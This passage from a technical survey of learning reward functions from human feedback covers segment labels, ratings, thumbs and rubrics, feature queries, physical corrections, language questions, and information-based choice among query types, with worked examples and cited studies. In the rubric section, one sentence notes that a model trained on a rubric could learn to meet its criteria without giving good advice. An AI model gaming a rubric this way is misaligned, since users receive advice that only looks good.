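The obvious remedy is to label smaller parts. In the restocking example of Cui and colleagues, the teacher can give a separate +1 or −1 to each segment of an arm movement instead of one label for the whole. If the teacher labels the ten steps in pairs and answers "no" to only one pair, there are three possibilities left, because the fault is in the first step of that pair, the second, or both. This takes five answers instead of one, and the teacher has to be able to judge each part separately. That can be hard, because a detour may look pointless until the teacher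 sees what the robot was avoiding.

Another possibility is to ask the teacher to point. Jeon and colleagues sketch a type of feedback they call credit assignment, in which the person picks the segment of a given length that has the highest reward:

$$P(\sigma \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\sigma)}}{\sum_{\sigma'} e^{\beta r(\sigma')}}$$

The sum covers every segment σ′ of that length, so a teacher choosing a three-step segment from a ten-step trajectory has eight options. In this hypothetical example, the teacher picks the best segment to show what went right. After a "no", the learner would want the teacher to pick the worst segment instead.

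A teacher watching a robot live can also use the timing and strength of the feedback. In COACH's robot test, the controller had buttons for −1, +1 and +4. A +1 or −1 applied mainly to what the robot had just done, because its influence halved with every 0.45 seconds further back in time. The influence of a +4 took almost four minutes to halve, longer than any training session. The trainer used it to reward a long sequence of actions at once, after using a ball to lead the robot to the cylinder.

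### Scores, returns and differences in one equation

The measurement reading has one big practical advantage, which is that it makes the mathematics simple. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, define a linear reward query as a set of states $s_1, \dots, s_N$ with weights $c_1, \dots, c_N$. The teacher's answer is

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j\, r(s_j) + \varepsilon$$

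where ε is normally distributed noise. Different weights turn this into different questions. Suppose, as before, that reaching the door is worth 5, each rug square is worth −1, and all other squares are worth nothing.

| Question | Weights | Answer without noise |
|---|---|---|
| What is a rug square worth? | 1 for that square | −1 |
| What is the route over three rug squares to the door worth? | 1 for every state on the route | 2 |
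| How much better is that route than a clean route to the door? | 1 for every state on the rug route, −1 for every state on the clean one | 2 − 5 = −3 |

The learner models the reward as a Gaussian process, which gives every state an estimated reward and an uncertainty and assumes that similar states have similar rewards. The teacher's answers can be scores for single states, scores for whole trajectories or differences between trajectories. After any of these, the learner can calculate its updated belief exactly, and that belief is again a Gaussian process. The learner can therefore combine all three kinds of answer without a separate method for each.

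An ordinary comparison doesn't fit perfectly, because the teacher says only which option is better. Lindner and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the teacher picks the first option with probability $(1 + r(s_a) - r(s_b))/2$. If the rewards are 0.8 and 0.5, the teacher picks the first option 65% of the time. Coding that choice as +1 and the other as −1 gives an average of 0.3, the difference in reward. The learner treats the errors as normally distributed, although they aren't.

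Lindner and colleagues choose questions according to what the robot has to decide. In their introductory example, a robot has four moves in which to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two plans might be best. Both pick up a cherry, and neither can reach a pear. Asking the person to rate the cherry or the pear would improve the learned reward without helping the robot choose a plan. The robot therefore needs only two ratings, for the apple and the corn, instead of four.

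The learner, IDRL, finds the two plausible policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, then asks the question that most reduces that uncertainty. In tests, simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and IDRL learned from 20 ratings of short clips. The table shows regret, meaning how far the final policy fell short of the best one.

| How the learner chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
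|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Trying to learn the reward everywhere did no better than asking at random, because the learner asked about parts of the corridor that didn't matter yet. IDRL first asked about clips near the starting position and moved on as the robot's policy improved. IDRL took about 40 hours to run, compared with two or three for the other methods. Its advantage was smaller in a driving task with comparisons, where it only slightly outperformed ordinary information gain, and on some standard movement tasks it did worse than random questions.

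Simulated teachers gave all the answers in these experiments, using the true reward function. The results are good evidence that a learner should consider its decision before asking for a rating, but they can't show that people can give ratings that behave like measurements.

### When the scale moves

People's ratings can vary at random or drift in one direction, and drift does more damage. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a study in which eight participants often gave different ratings to trajectories that had earned similar rewards, which a simulated teacher would have rated alike. The paper's method, R4, still performed only slightly worse with the human ratings than with simulated ones, so it can tolerate a good deal of inconsistency.

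More data won't correct a steady drift in a teacher's scores. Suppose a teacher with the "Compromise" reward has become stricter and now gives every route one point less. They score the edge route (C) at 2, which is what "Speed" predicts. A learner that treats this score as accurate will become more confident in "Speed" each time the teacher repeats it. A comparison avoids this problem because the teacher takes one point off both routes.

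The learner can get some of the same protection from ratings by comparing them. If the strict teacher also scores the route across the rug (A) at 0, C's two-point lead fits only "Compromise". This works if the teacher gave both ratings under the same standard, so the learner should compare ratings from the same session. Using only the differences discards the absolute level of the ratings.

A learner can also avoid treating the labels as numbers. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to predict which rating a person will give each trajectory, using a multi-class loss function. The gap between "bad" and "average" then doesn't have to equal the gap between "average" and "good". The teacher still has to mean roughly the same thing by "good" from one day to the next.

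### Thumbs and rubrics for language models

For a language model, a label can be a thumbs up or down on a single answer. A simple model of the rater is

$$P(\text{thumbs up}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - \tau)}}$$

where $r$ is the answer's reward and τ is the rater's threshold. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the threshold in place of a second answer, so a thumbs up amounts to preferring the answer to an imagined one that is just good enough. If an answer has a reward of 2, a rater with a threshold of 1 approves it 73% of the time. If the rater has got used to better answers and the threshold has risen to 3, the figure is 27%. Automatic checks of whether a mathematical answer is correct are also binary labels, but their threshold doesn't move.

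A rubric splits the judgement into several smaller ones. A person, or another language model, checks the answer against a list of criteria and adds up the points. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives 5 points for telling the user to seek emergency care and 2 for explaining the symptoms, and subtracts 4 for a wrong dose. An answer that recommends emergency care but gives a wrong dose and doesn't explain the symptoms scores 1, and the points for each criterion show the learner where the answer went wrong. This is the same remedy as labelling parts of a robot's movement, except that the parts are qualities of the answer instead of stretches of time.

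But such a rubric is also a hand-written linear reward function, with the criteria as features and the points as weights. Judging each criterion may be easy, but whoever chose 5, 2 and −4 could have made the same kind of mistake as the experts who designed rewards for the hungry creature. A model trained on the rubric could still learn to meet the criteria without giving good advice. One way to check the points is to ask people to compare whole answers and see whether the rubric ranks them the same way.

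Ratings can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* combines the two to pick the best items from a larger set, assuming that each item has a single underlying value that produces both its ratings and its comparison results. Suppose someone wants the best three of 16 answers. There are 120 possible pairs, but 16 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings might narrow the set to six answers, which form only 15 pairs. The teacher would still need comparisons to rank those six, but wouldn't waste effort comparing answers that are obviously bad.

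Fitzgerald and colleagues compared the two kinds of question directly in their robot simulations. When every query type had the same cost, INQUIRE started with demonstrations or corrections and then requested mostly comparisons. It requested more yes-or-no labels when a label cost half as much as a comparison. Real people sometimes contradict their own standard, but the simulated teacher never did. If a teacher with the "Speed" reward says "no" to A by mistake, the learner's probability for "Speed" falls from 33% to 22%. If the same teacher mistakenly demonstrates C, their second choice, it falls only to 29%.

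## The case for asking about features and for corrections

A teacher who picks the way round the rug (B) over the way across it (A) may want to protect the rug, or may like robots to keep close to the wall. The choice is the same in both cases, but the reason matters because the two teachers would want different things in a room without a rug. The learner could collect more choices until they clearly favor one explanation, or it could ask directly, "Does the rug matter?"

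In the four-route example, a teacher with the "Speed" reward would say no, and a teacher with either of the other two would say yes. If one answer in ten is wrong, a "no" has a probability of 0.9 under "Speed" and 0.1 under each of the others, so the learner's belief becomes 0.82 for "Speed", 0.09 for "Off the rug" and 0.09 for "Compromise". A demonstration of A raised the probability of "Speed" only to 0.67.

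A "yes" lowers "Speed" to 5% and puts the other two rewards at 47% each. On average, the question gives 0.48 bits, compared with 0.22 for a demonstration and 0.20 for the best comparison. Much of this advantage comes from the assumption that the teacher is right nine times out of ten. If the teacher were wrong one time in four, the question would give only 0.17 bits.

INQUIRE's accepted and rejected sets can't represent such an answer, but a learner using Bayes' rule only needs to work out how likely each answer is under each reward function.

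### Four forms of feature query

In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) studied how people ask about features. They showed 12 people two videos of each of four invented tasks, such as stacking coloured circles into a "sandwich", and let them ask anything before and while they tried the task themselves. Most of the questions were about features, and these took four forms.

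| Form | Pattern | A participant's question | The same form applied to the rug | Share of feature queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance test | Does this feature matter? | "Does the way in which I grasp this matter?" | Does the rug matter? | 28% |
| Invariance test | Does it have to have this value? | "Small circles are always one red and some blues?" | Does the robot have to stay completely off the rug? | 35% |
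| Value test | Can it have this value? | "Can I do the motion without tilting this?" | Can the robot touch the edge of the rug? | 27% |
| Value request | What values can it have? | "How far do I lower it?" | How much of the rug can the robot touch? | 10% |

A relevance test shows whether a feature belongs in the reward, but not how much weight it should have. Someone who says that the rug matters might accept a detour of one second or of one minute to protect it. The other forms help the learner estimate the weight. Once the teacher has said that the rug matters, for example, the learner can ask the value test in the table. A teacher with the "Off the rug" reward would say no, because they would rather the robot stayed put than touched the edge. If the teacher says yes, the learner's probability for "Compromise" rises to 82%, again assuming that one answer in ten is wrong.

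Some features, such as the angle of a robot's wrist, are hard to put into words, but a robot can show what it means instead. In a second experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz had a humanoid robot hold a bottle at different heights and ask whether it could pour from there. In the first experiment, people also used a gesture or an action with 59% of their questions about features.

### Asking for the reason behind a choice

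A learner can also ask about features after a comparison. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, have the robot show two trajectories, ask which one the person prefers, and then ask which feature was most responsible for the difference. They assume that people tend to name the feature that contributes most:

$$P(f \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w_f\, |\Delta\phi_f|}}{\sum_{i} e^{\beta\, w_i\, |\Delta\phi_i|}}$$

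Here $|\Delta\phi_f|$ is the size of the difference between the two trajectories in feature $f$, and $w_f$ is the weight of that feature.

Suppose one route is two seconds faster than another and crosses two fewer rug squares. A hurried teacher values each second saved at 2 points and each rug square avoided at 1. A careful teacher swaps these values. Both gain 6 points from the better route, so the learner can't tell from the choice which teacher it has. But with β at ln 2, the hurried teacher gives time as the reason with probability 2⁴/(2⁴ + 2²) = 80%, and the careful teacher does so with probability 20%. If the learner started with even odds, the answer "time" would raise its probability that the teacher is hurried to 80%.

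The formula makes sense only if the learner describes each feature so that its weight is positive. If a feature had a large negative weight, the formula would predict that people were least likely to name it, even though it mattered most to them.

Basu and colleagues tested the extra question in a driving simulator with seven features, such as speed and distance from other cars. Across 20 different sets of true weights, the learner's estimates were more accurate after the same number of rounds when it also asked for the reason. Ten students then answered 20 rounds with the extra question and 20 without it, and watched the resulting cars in ten new situations. They chose the car trained with reasons 74% of the time. But each round with the extra question contained two questions, so part of the benefit may come from collecting up to twice as many answers.

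Asking about features after each comparison may also make the comparisons more reliable. In a pilot with a few people, the estimated β for comparisons was 1.6 without the feature question and 5.65 with it. For two options one point apart, this means picking the better one more than 99% of the time instead of 83%. Basu and colleagues suggest that β was higher because their learner chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which made them easier to compare.

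The features people don't mention when explaining a choice can also be informative. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) give the example of choosing between two mushrooms described by six features. If someone explains their choice by colour and shape, the learner infers that the other four features, such as weight and smell, didn't affect it. The learner can then swap any combination of those four between the mushrooms and assume the person's choice would stay the same. One answer therefore yields up to 15 extra training examples.

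In a study with 36 people, this method learned more accurate rewards than comparisons alone, especially when only a few features mattered. The evidence about effort is less clear. People who compared the mushrooms feature by feature took longer and found it harder to describe their preferences than people who only compared whole mushrooms. A third group compared features and also wrote descriptions, but reported no such difficulty and did not take significantly longer. It is hard to see why extra work would make the task easier, and with 12 people per group the difference may be due to chance.

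The learner can also name a feature before the comparison. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* identifies a feature that earlier demonstrations covered badly, such as distance from a laptop. It discards its conclusions about that feature, which leads it to choose pairs that differ in it, and asks the teacher to focus on it. In a study with 12 people, each step significantly improved the learned reward after ten comparisons, and the two worked better together. The researchers told the robot which feature was in doubt, so the study didn't test what happens when the robot identifies the wrong one.

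The same paper's simulations showed a drawback to narrow questions. When only one feature was in doubt, naming it helped at first, but the learned reward later got worse. Answers about only the laptop can't show how to balance it against everything else. One participant also reported being unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

### Feature questions alongside demonstrations and labels

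Feature queries can also reduce the number of other questions a learner needs. In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) taught a robot nine spatial concepts, such as "above", "near" and "upright". In a demonstration, the teacher arranges objects in a simulator to show the concept. In a label query, the robot arranges the objects and the teacher says whether they fit it. In the three feature queries, the robot asks whether the concept concerns a single object, whether absolute or relative position matters, and whether size matters. It uses the answers to discard irrelevant measurements.

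Those three answers sped up learning considerably for all nine concepts, with both demonstrations and labels. Demonstrations worked better than labels of random arrangements for seven of the nine, because random arrangements rarely show those concepts, giving about eight positive examples for every hundred negative ones. The exceptions were "near" and "forward", which random arrangements often show. With the feature questions, learning levelled off after 200 to 300 demonstrations.

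Bobu and colleagues then let the robot choose which arrangements to show. It mixed random arrangements with ones it was unsure about, and also varied examples of the rarer kind. Labels could then reach about 80% accuracy after 500 queries. An expert could answer that many in ten minutes, but would need 50 minutes to give 500 demonstrations.

These comparisons are useful for judging the relative value of the questions, but the answers came from a program that knew the exact definition of each concept. The feature questions also couldn't have worked alone, because knowing that size is irrelevant to "above" helps the robot learn more from its examples but doesn't explain what "above" means.

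### From one push to a whole trajectory

A correction lets the teacher show what is wrong without naming it. If a robot carries a mug too high above the table, for example, someone can push its arm down. A robot arm that works near people typically gives way to the push and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, proposed treating the push as evidence about the reward. Their method has five steps:

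1. The robot plans the best trajectory under its current weights, $\xi_R$, and starts to follow it.
2. The person pushes the arm, which changes one point of the trajectory.
3. The robot spreads that change along the rest of the trajectory. The result, $\xi_H$, is its guess at what the person wanted.
4. It assumes that the person prefers $\xi_H$ to $\xi_R$ and adjusts its weights accordingly.
5. It plans a new trajectory with the new weights and continues the same task.

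The formulas for steps 3 and 4 are

$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U_H, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(\phi(\xi_H) - \phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

The vector $U_H$ contains the force of the push when it happened and zeros at all other times. The number μ sets how far the trajectory bends, and the matrix $A$ links each point to its neighbours. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) explains that using ordinary distance instead would move only the point that the person pushed.

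Suppose the trajectory has five points with both ends fixed, and the push lowers the middle point by 10 centimetres. With the matrix that Losey and colleagues use, the points on either side drop by 5 centimetres each. If the feature is the total height of the five points, it falls by 20 centimetres. With α at 0.01, the weight on height falls by 0.2, so a weight that started at zero becomes −0.2. The robot therefore keeps the mug lower for the rest of the trip, including over a second table where the person never corrected it.

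The update comes from a version of the Boltzmann model in which people choose a trajectory with a high reward but also avoid pushing harder than necessary. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the usual sum over all trajectories, which leaves only the difference in reward between $\xi_H$ and $\xi_R$. To react quickly enough, the robot keeps only its best estimate of the weights instead of a full belief. It can therefore learn from a push, but it can't calculate whether asking for one would be worthwhile.

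Ten people tested the method on a robot arm that carried a cup. Depending on the task, the arm tilted the cup, held it too high or moved it over a laptop. When the robot learned from their pushes, people used significantly less force, spent less time pushing and got better results. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted, compared with 1.7 for a robot that ignored pushes and returned to its path. They didn't find the learning robot more predictable. The study shows that learning from pushes is better than ignoring them, but it didn't compare pushes with other kinds of answer. The robot also considered only two features in each task, its velocity and the one that needed correcting.

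### Pushes that change too much

With more features, a push can teach the robot something the person didn't intend. Someone who pushes the arm down to lower a cup may also tilt it, and the update then changes the weights on both height and tilt. Losey and colleagues therefore tried updating only the weight on the feature that changed most. If a push lowers the cup a lot and tilts it a little, the robot learns about height and ignores the tilt. The person can still correct the tilt with another push.

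Twelve people compared this rule with the original one. When both height and tilt were wrong at the start, updating one feature at a time produced more accurate weights. When only height was wrong, it protected the tilt from accidental changes but did worse at correcting the height. It led to fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, and people felt that they had to undo fewer mistakes. But they didn't push with significantly less force or for significantly less time.

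Several pushes together may also reveal something that no single push does, according to *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021). For example, someone might push a cup away from a laptop, see that it now passes close to a vase, and push it halfway back. The second push on its own suggests that the laptop doesn't matter much, but the two together show how the person balances the laptop against the vase.

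### Questions in ordinary language

A teacher who can use ordinary language can answer several feature queries at once, for example by saying, "The edge is fine, but keep off the middle." The choice space then contains every sentence the teacher could say. Most of those sentences don't stand for a particular route, so the learner needs an answer model, which gives the probability of each answer under each reward function.

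Suppose the robot asks, "How should I treat the rug?" and the teacher replies, "Try not to scuff it." A language model might estimate the probability of that exact reply at 2% under "Off the rug" and "Compromise", and at 0.2% under "Speed". Only the ratios between these probabilities matter for the update, so the learner doesn't have to list the teacher's other possible replies. Its belief becomes 48% for each of the first two rewards and 5% for "Speed".

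Choosing the question is harder, because expected information gain is an average over all possible answers. The learner can't list every sentence a person might say, so it has to generate a sample of plausible replies and work out how each would change its belief. If the sample leaves out the kinds of replies people really give, the learner may pick a poor question.

*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) presents an early version of this approach. Its definition allows any question and any answer, but its experiments used only yes-or-no questions. A program had to find out which of ten products a shopper wanted, with GPT-4 playing the shopper. The program had GPT-4 suggest eight questions and judge which products would fit each answer, then asked the question with the highest expected information gain.

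Over 150 shopping tasks, the program did better with three questions than GPT-4 did with four chosen without this calculation. Ten equally likely products have about 3.3 bits of uncertainty, and a question that splits them evenly gives 1 bit, so three good questions leave only one or two products. The program treated every answer as certain, like a learner with an infinite β, so one misunderstood reply could have eliminated the product the shopper wanted. This is more likely with a real shopper than with a simulated one whose instructions include the right product.

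### When the learner lacks the feature

The main objection to feature queries is that the learner must already have the feature. A robot that has no measurement for rugs can't ask whether the rug matters. Corrections have the same problem, because the robot still has to explain the push with the features it has. Suppose it measures its distance from a laptop but not from the newspaper next to it, and someone pushes the cup away from the newspaper. The robot will conclude that it should stay further from the laptop, even in rooms with no newspaper. *Asking Smarter Questions* mentions methods that check how well any of the robot's candidate rewards explains the person's input, which at least lets the robot detect that something is missing.

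People can then teach it the missing feature. The concepts that Bobu and colleagues taught their robot are features of this kind. The robot first learned each concept from exact positions in a simulator, then used the result to label 80,000 simulated scenes and train a version that works from a depth camera's view. For most concepts, that version classified at least 80% of test scenes correctly after 500 human answers. Giving 500 answers may be reasonable for a feature that many tasks share, but it is a lot of work for one newspaper.

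Comparisons can also supply a missing feature. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) keeps the hand-written features and trains a neural network on the user's choices to add another. The new feature can capture something complex about that person's preferences, but it has no name. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that their questions require features that people can understand, so a learner that found a feature this way might still be unable to ask about it.

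The teacher can point out what the learner should measure. In *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, Losey describes a robot whose teacher uses words and markers to indicate the relevant objects, such as a cup and a coffee maker. An open question could likewise prompt the teacher to mention the newspaper. The robot would still have to recognise the newspaper and work out whether the teacher cares about touching it, covering it or spilling coffee on it.

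### When people give the wrong reason

People may also be wrong about why they prefer something, but random mistakes do limited harm. When Basu and colleagues simulated people who named features at random, the learner did about as well as it would have done with comparisons alone. Letting people answer "I don't know" also helped. After 40 rounds with one set of true weights, the learner's total probability for weights close to the true ones was about 0.8 with this option and 0.6 without it. But the figure fell to 0.23 when the learner tried to predict who would say "I don't know" and chose its questions accordingly. Basu and colleagues suspected that this prediction worked badly with volume removal, the rule they used to choose questions.

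Consistent mistakes are more serious. Basu and colleagues report from earlier research that people who prefer a timid autonomous car may think they want one that drives the way they do. The mushroom study can't show how common such mistakes are, because Peng and colleagues gave participants a reward function and trained them to calculate scores with it. The participants were therefore explaining preferences they had been given rather than their own.

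Suppose a teacher with the "Speed" reward is asked whether the rug matters and says "yes" because that seems like the responsible answer. This lowers the probability of "Speed" to 5%. If the learner asks again and treats the second "yes" as independent evidence, the probability falls below 1%. Choices between actual routes can slowly correct the error. After a single mistaken "yes", the teacher would have to pick A over B three times before "Speed" became the most probable reward again.

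## The case for letting the learner choose the query type

The best question at the start can be useless a few answers later. "Does the rug matter?" separates a teacher with the "Speed" reward from the other two. Once the learner has a reliable "yes", it gains nothing by asking again. It now needs to know whether the teacher prefers the long way round (B) or the edge (C), which a comparison can show. On this view, no query type is best throughout, so the learner should choose the type as well as the question.

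To choose between query types, the learner has to compare a demonstration and a yes-or-no label on the same scale. Jeon and colleagues point out that a shared model of the teacher provides that scale. If the learner can calculate how likely each answer is under each reward, it can also calculate how much it should expect to learn from any question.

### Measuring every question in bits

The expected information gain of a question $q$ is

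$$\text{EIG}(q) = \sum_r P(r) \sum_{c \in C(q)} P(c \mid r)\, \log_2 \frac{P(c \mid r)}{P(c)}$$

where $P(r)$ is the learner's current belief in a reward and $P(c)$ is its overall probability for an answer, averaged over the rewards. The fraction is above 1 when a reward makes an answer more likely than the learner expected, and the logarithm turns it into bits.

If the learner asks for a label on route A, using INQUIRE's definition of "yes", the teacher says yes with probability 1/2 under "Speed" and 1/8 under each of the other two rewards, so the learner expects a yes with probability 1/4. If "Speed" is true, a yes contributes ½ × log₂ 2 = 0.50 bits and a no contributes ½ × log₂ ⅔ = −0.29 bits, for a total of 0.21. The total is 0.07 under each of the other rewards. The expected information gain is the average of the three totals, 0.116 bits.

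A question with $k$ possible answers gives at most log₂ $k$ bits. The limit is 1 bit for a comparison, a label or any other two-way question. For a demonstration, it is 2 bits when there are four routes and 20 bits when there are ten steps with four actions at each step. A question reaches its limit only if all the answers are equally likely and the teacher's reward fully determines the answer. The learner also can't gain more bits than its uncertainty about the reward, which is 1.58 bits in the route example.

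The table gives the values for β = ln 2. In the last column, the learner has ruled out "Speed" and gives the other two rewards a probability of 50% each.

| Question | Ceiling (bits) | At the start | After ruling out "Speed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2 | 0.218 | 0.133 |
| Best comparison | 1 | 0.204 (A and B) | 0.167 (B and C) |
| Best label | 1 | 0.116 (on A) | 0.124 (on C) |
| "Does the rug matter?", no errors | 1 | 0.918 | 0 |
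| "Does the rug matter?", one error in ten | 1 | 0.479 | 0 |

The demonstration is slightly better than the comparison at the start and clearly worse afterwards. Once only two rewards are left, the learner can ask the teacher to compare the two routes that those rewards rank differently. A teacher who is free to show any route might show A, but teachers with either reward show A equally often, so it wouldn't help the learner tell which reward is right.

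The ranking also depends on how reliable the teacher is. If β doubles, the initial values rise to 0.69 for the demonstration, 0.52 for the comparison and 0.39 for the label. The demonstration then has a higher value than the feature question that the teacher answers wrongly one time in ten. A learner that overestimates the teacher's reliability for one query type will therefore choose that type too often.

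### Taking the teacher's effort into account

A demonstration usually takes more work than a yes or no, so it may make sense for the learner to weigh the information a query provides against the effort of answering it. Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned an effort value of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a binary label. These numbers are examples rather than measurements of how hard people find each task.

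INQUIRE divides the bits of information a query provides by the logarithm of its cost. In the route example, this leads to a different first query than dividing by the cost itself.

| Question | Bits | Cost | Bits ÷ cost | Bits ÷ log of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.218 | 20 | 0.011 | 0.073 |
| Comparison of A and B | 0.204 | 10 | 0.020 | 0.088 |
| Label on A | 0.116 | 5 | 0.023 | 0.072 |

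Plain division ranks the label first. The logarithm shrinks the differences in cost, so a demonstration's cost counts as less than twice a label's instead of four times, and the comparison ranks first.

A drawback of dividing by the logarithm is that the ranking depends on the units of cost. If a designer rescales the same costs to 8, 4 and 2, plain division gives the same ranking as before, but the logarithmic rule now puts the label first. A cost of exactly 1 would make the learner divide by zero.

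Bıyık and colleagues subtract the teacher's effort from the information a question provides, as they do when deciding whether to ask another comparison. This requires a rate for converting effort into bits. With the effort values of 20, 10 and 5, a rate of 0.01 bits per unit of effort favours the comparison and a rate of 0.02 favours the label. At 0.03, the converted effort exceeds the information for all three questions, so the learner should stop. Subtraction makes the designer state how much the teacher's time is worth. It also determines when the learner should stop, which neither form of division can do.

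### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

The simplest way to mix query types is to fix the order in advance. According to Jeon and colleagues, Ibarz and colleagues did this for Atari games in 2018 by training a reward model on human demonstrations and then refining it with comparisons. DemPref, a method first published in 2019, uses the same order for robots. It forms a rough estimate of the reward weights from demonstrations, then chooses comparisons to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

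In the journal version, Bıyık and colleagues give a proof that collecting demonstrations before comparisons yields at least as much information as the reverse. A demonstration that the teacher records without guidance from the learner adds the same evidence whenever it arrives, but the learner can use it to choose a better comparison. If the teacher demonstrates B, for example, the most useful comparison is B with C, worth 0.165 bits. If the learner had chosen its comparison before the demonstration, it would have picked A with B, which is worth only 0.130 bits once the teacher has demonstrated B.

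For a single comparison, the result follows immediately, since the best question after the demonstration is at least as good as any other. For a series of comparisons, the proof has a gap. It assumes that picking the best question at each step produces a series at least as good as the one chosen without the demonstration, but a learner that doesn't plan ahead can't guarantee that. In four simulated tasks, the learned weights were consistently but only slightly more accurate when one demonstration came before 15 comparisons instead of after them.

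Having a demonstration at all made much more difference. In simulation, a learner with one demonstration and ten comparisons did as well as a learner with only comparisons that had 30 of them in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task and 20 in a robot arm task. More demonstrations didn't always help. With the arm, learning was slower when it started from three demonstrations than from one, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of demonstrations in that task.

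They also had 15 people train a real robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They chose those numbers so that a simulated learner would get about equally close to the true reward either way. People judged the robot trained on the mixture significantly better at the task and preferred that method. Many struggled to steer the arm, and the robot trained only on demonstrations often put so much weight on avoiding an obstacle that it never reached for the goal. The study is good evidence for adding comparisons when demonstrations are difficult to give. No one trained the arm with comparisons alone, so the study can't show how much the single demonstration contributed.

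A fixed order of query types works better if the learner aims its later questions at gaps in the earlier data. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* does this, and in simulation it beat ordinary active comparison learning by up to 30.8% when it could ask only a few questions.

### Why demonstrations run out

A fixed order of query types still leaves the designer to decide when to switch. Jeon and colleagues tested whether a learner that picks the type itself would find the same order. They used eight grid worlds of 25 × 25 coloured squares, in which the reward was a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values along the route. After the learner asked ten questions about four of the worlds, the researchers measured how well its remaining candidate rewards worked in the other four. They repeated this with 50 true rewards.

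Learning from demonstrations alone was fast at first but soon stalled, while learning from comparisons alone was slower but eventually more precise. The learner that could use both ended with lower regret than demonstrations alone achieved, and reached that level with fewer questions than comparisons alone needed.

The simulated teacher never made mistakes, which helps to explain why demonstrations stopped providing new information. For example, a variant of the "Off the rug" reward might also rank B first but prefer the edge (C) to staying put (D). An error-free teacher would demonstrate B under either version, however many times the learner asked. Asking the teacher to compare C and D would tell the two rewards apart immediately. A demonstration from a different starting point could also do so, but only if the two rewards have different best routes from there.

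*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the full set of comparisons, meaning every possible pair of trajectories, leaves less ambiguity about the weights than demonstrations or corrections do. A comparison can rank any two trajectories, while a demonstration or a correction only ranks trajectories that share a starting state. But the result concerns what comparisons can eventually achieve, so it doesn't show that the next question should be a comparison.

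The grid-world test scored demonstrations and comparisons differently, which could favor demonstrations unfairly. Jeon and colleagues proposed choosing queries by expected information gain, but in this test the learner chose the query that would leave the fewest candidate rewards. They counted the average number left after a demonstration, but the number left after the less helpful answer to a comparison. Suppose 12 equally likely rewards remain, and the best comparison would leave either 8 or 4. It would leave 6.7 on average, but the rule scores it as 8, so the learner would instead choose a demonstration that leaves 7 on average.

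This mismatch favours demonstrations only when no pair of trajectories splits the candidates evenly, because with an even split the average and the worst case are the same. It might have prolonged the early run of demonstrations, but it can't explain why comparisons won later, since comparisons were held to the stricter standard.

### Fixed rules against calculated choices

*Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries* (Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova, 2018) compared fixed rules for choosing queries with a learner that works out the value of each question. The robot was learning to recognise which objects on a table were main dishes, snacks, fruit or drinks, not learning a reward, but it faced the same choice between query types. It could ask the teacher to show an example of a class (a demonstration), ask what a particular object was (a label), or ask which of its 90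 measurements were relevant (a feature query, allowed once).

The fixed rules all began with the feature query. One then asked only for demonstrations, another only for labels, and the last for a few demonstrations followed by labels. The calculating learner instead scored its current state of knowledge, $s$, as

$$U(s) = w_1\,\text{ACD}(s) + w_2\,\text{CDU}(s)$$

The first term (average classifier discriminability) measures how sharply the robot distinguishes the most likely member of each class from the least likely. The second (class distribution uniformity) measures how evenly its examples cover the classes. For every possible question, the robot simulated updating on each answer it might get and averaged the resulting scores. It asked the question with the highest average only if that average was higher than its current score, and otherwise waited.

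In the easier of two tasks, packing a lunchbox, the fixed rules and the calculating learner levelled off after about 20 questions, while learners that used only demonstrations or only labels needed about 40. Most of this benefit seems to come from the feature query. A learner that picked types at random did no better than the single-type learners until it happened to ask about features, and then it improved abruptly.

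Calculating the value of each question helped in only one condition. In the other task, preparing lunch, objects changed along the way, as when someone sliced a banana. When the scene changed at every step, the calculating learner did about as well as the fixed rules. When it changed only every 20 steps, the calculating learner did significantly better than all the others after 50 questions. It spread its 60 questions over 374 steps and mostly asked just after a change, while the others used theirs in the first 60 steps on nearly identical scenes. Its advantage therefore came from choosing when to ask. It also requested many more demonstrations than the fixed rule that mixed them with labels, which asked for only eight. In the slowly changing scene, demonstrations made up 52% of its questions, and its score did not account for the extra work. One of the authors played the teacher throughout.

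### How INQUIRE chooses

INQUIRE applies the same idea to rewards, with demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and binary labels. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe a loop that runs once for every question:

1. The learner keeps a sample of weight vectors that represent its belief, and generates a set of trajectories from its current state by taking random actions.
2. It calculates $e^{\beta r}$ for every trajectory under every weight vector.
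3. From those numbers it works out the probability of each answer to each possible question, for all four types.
4. It finds the question of each type with the highest expected information gain.
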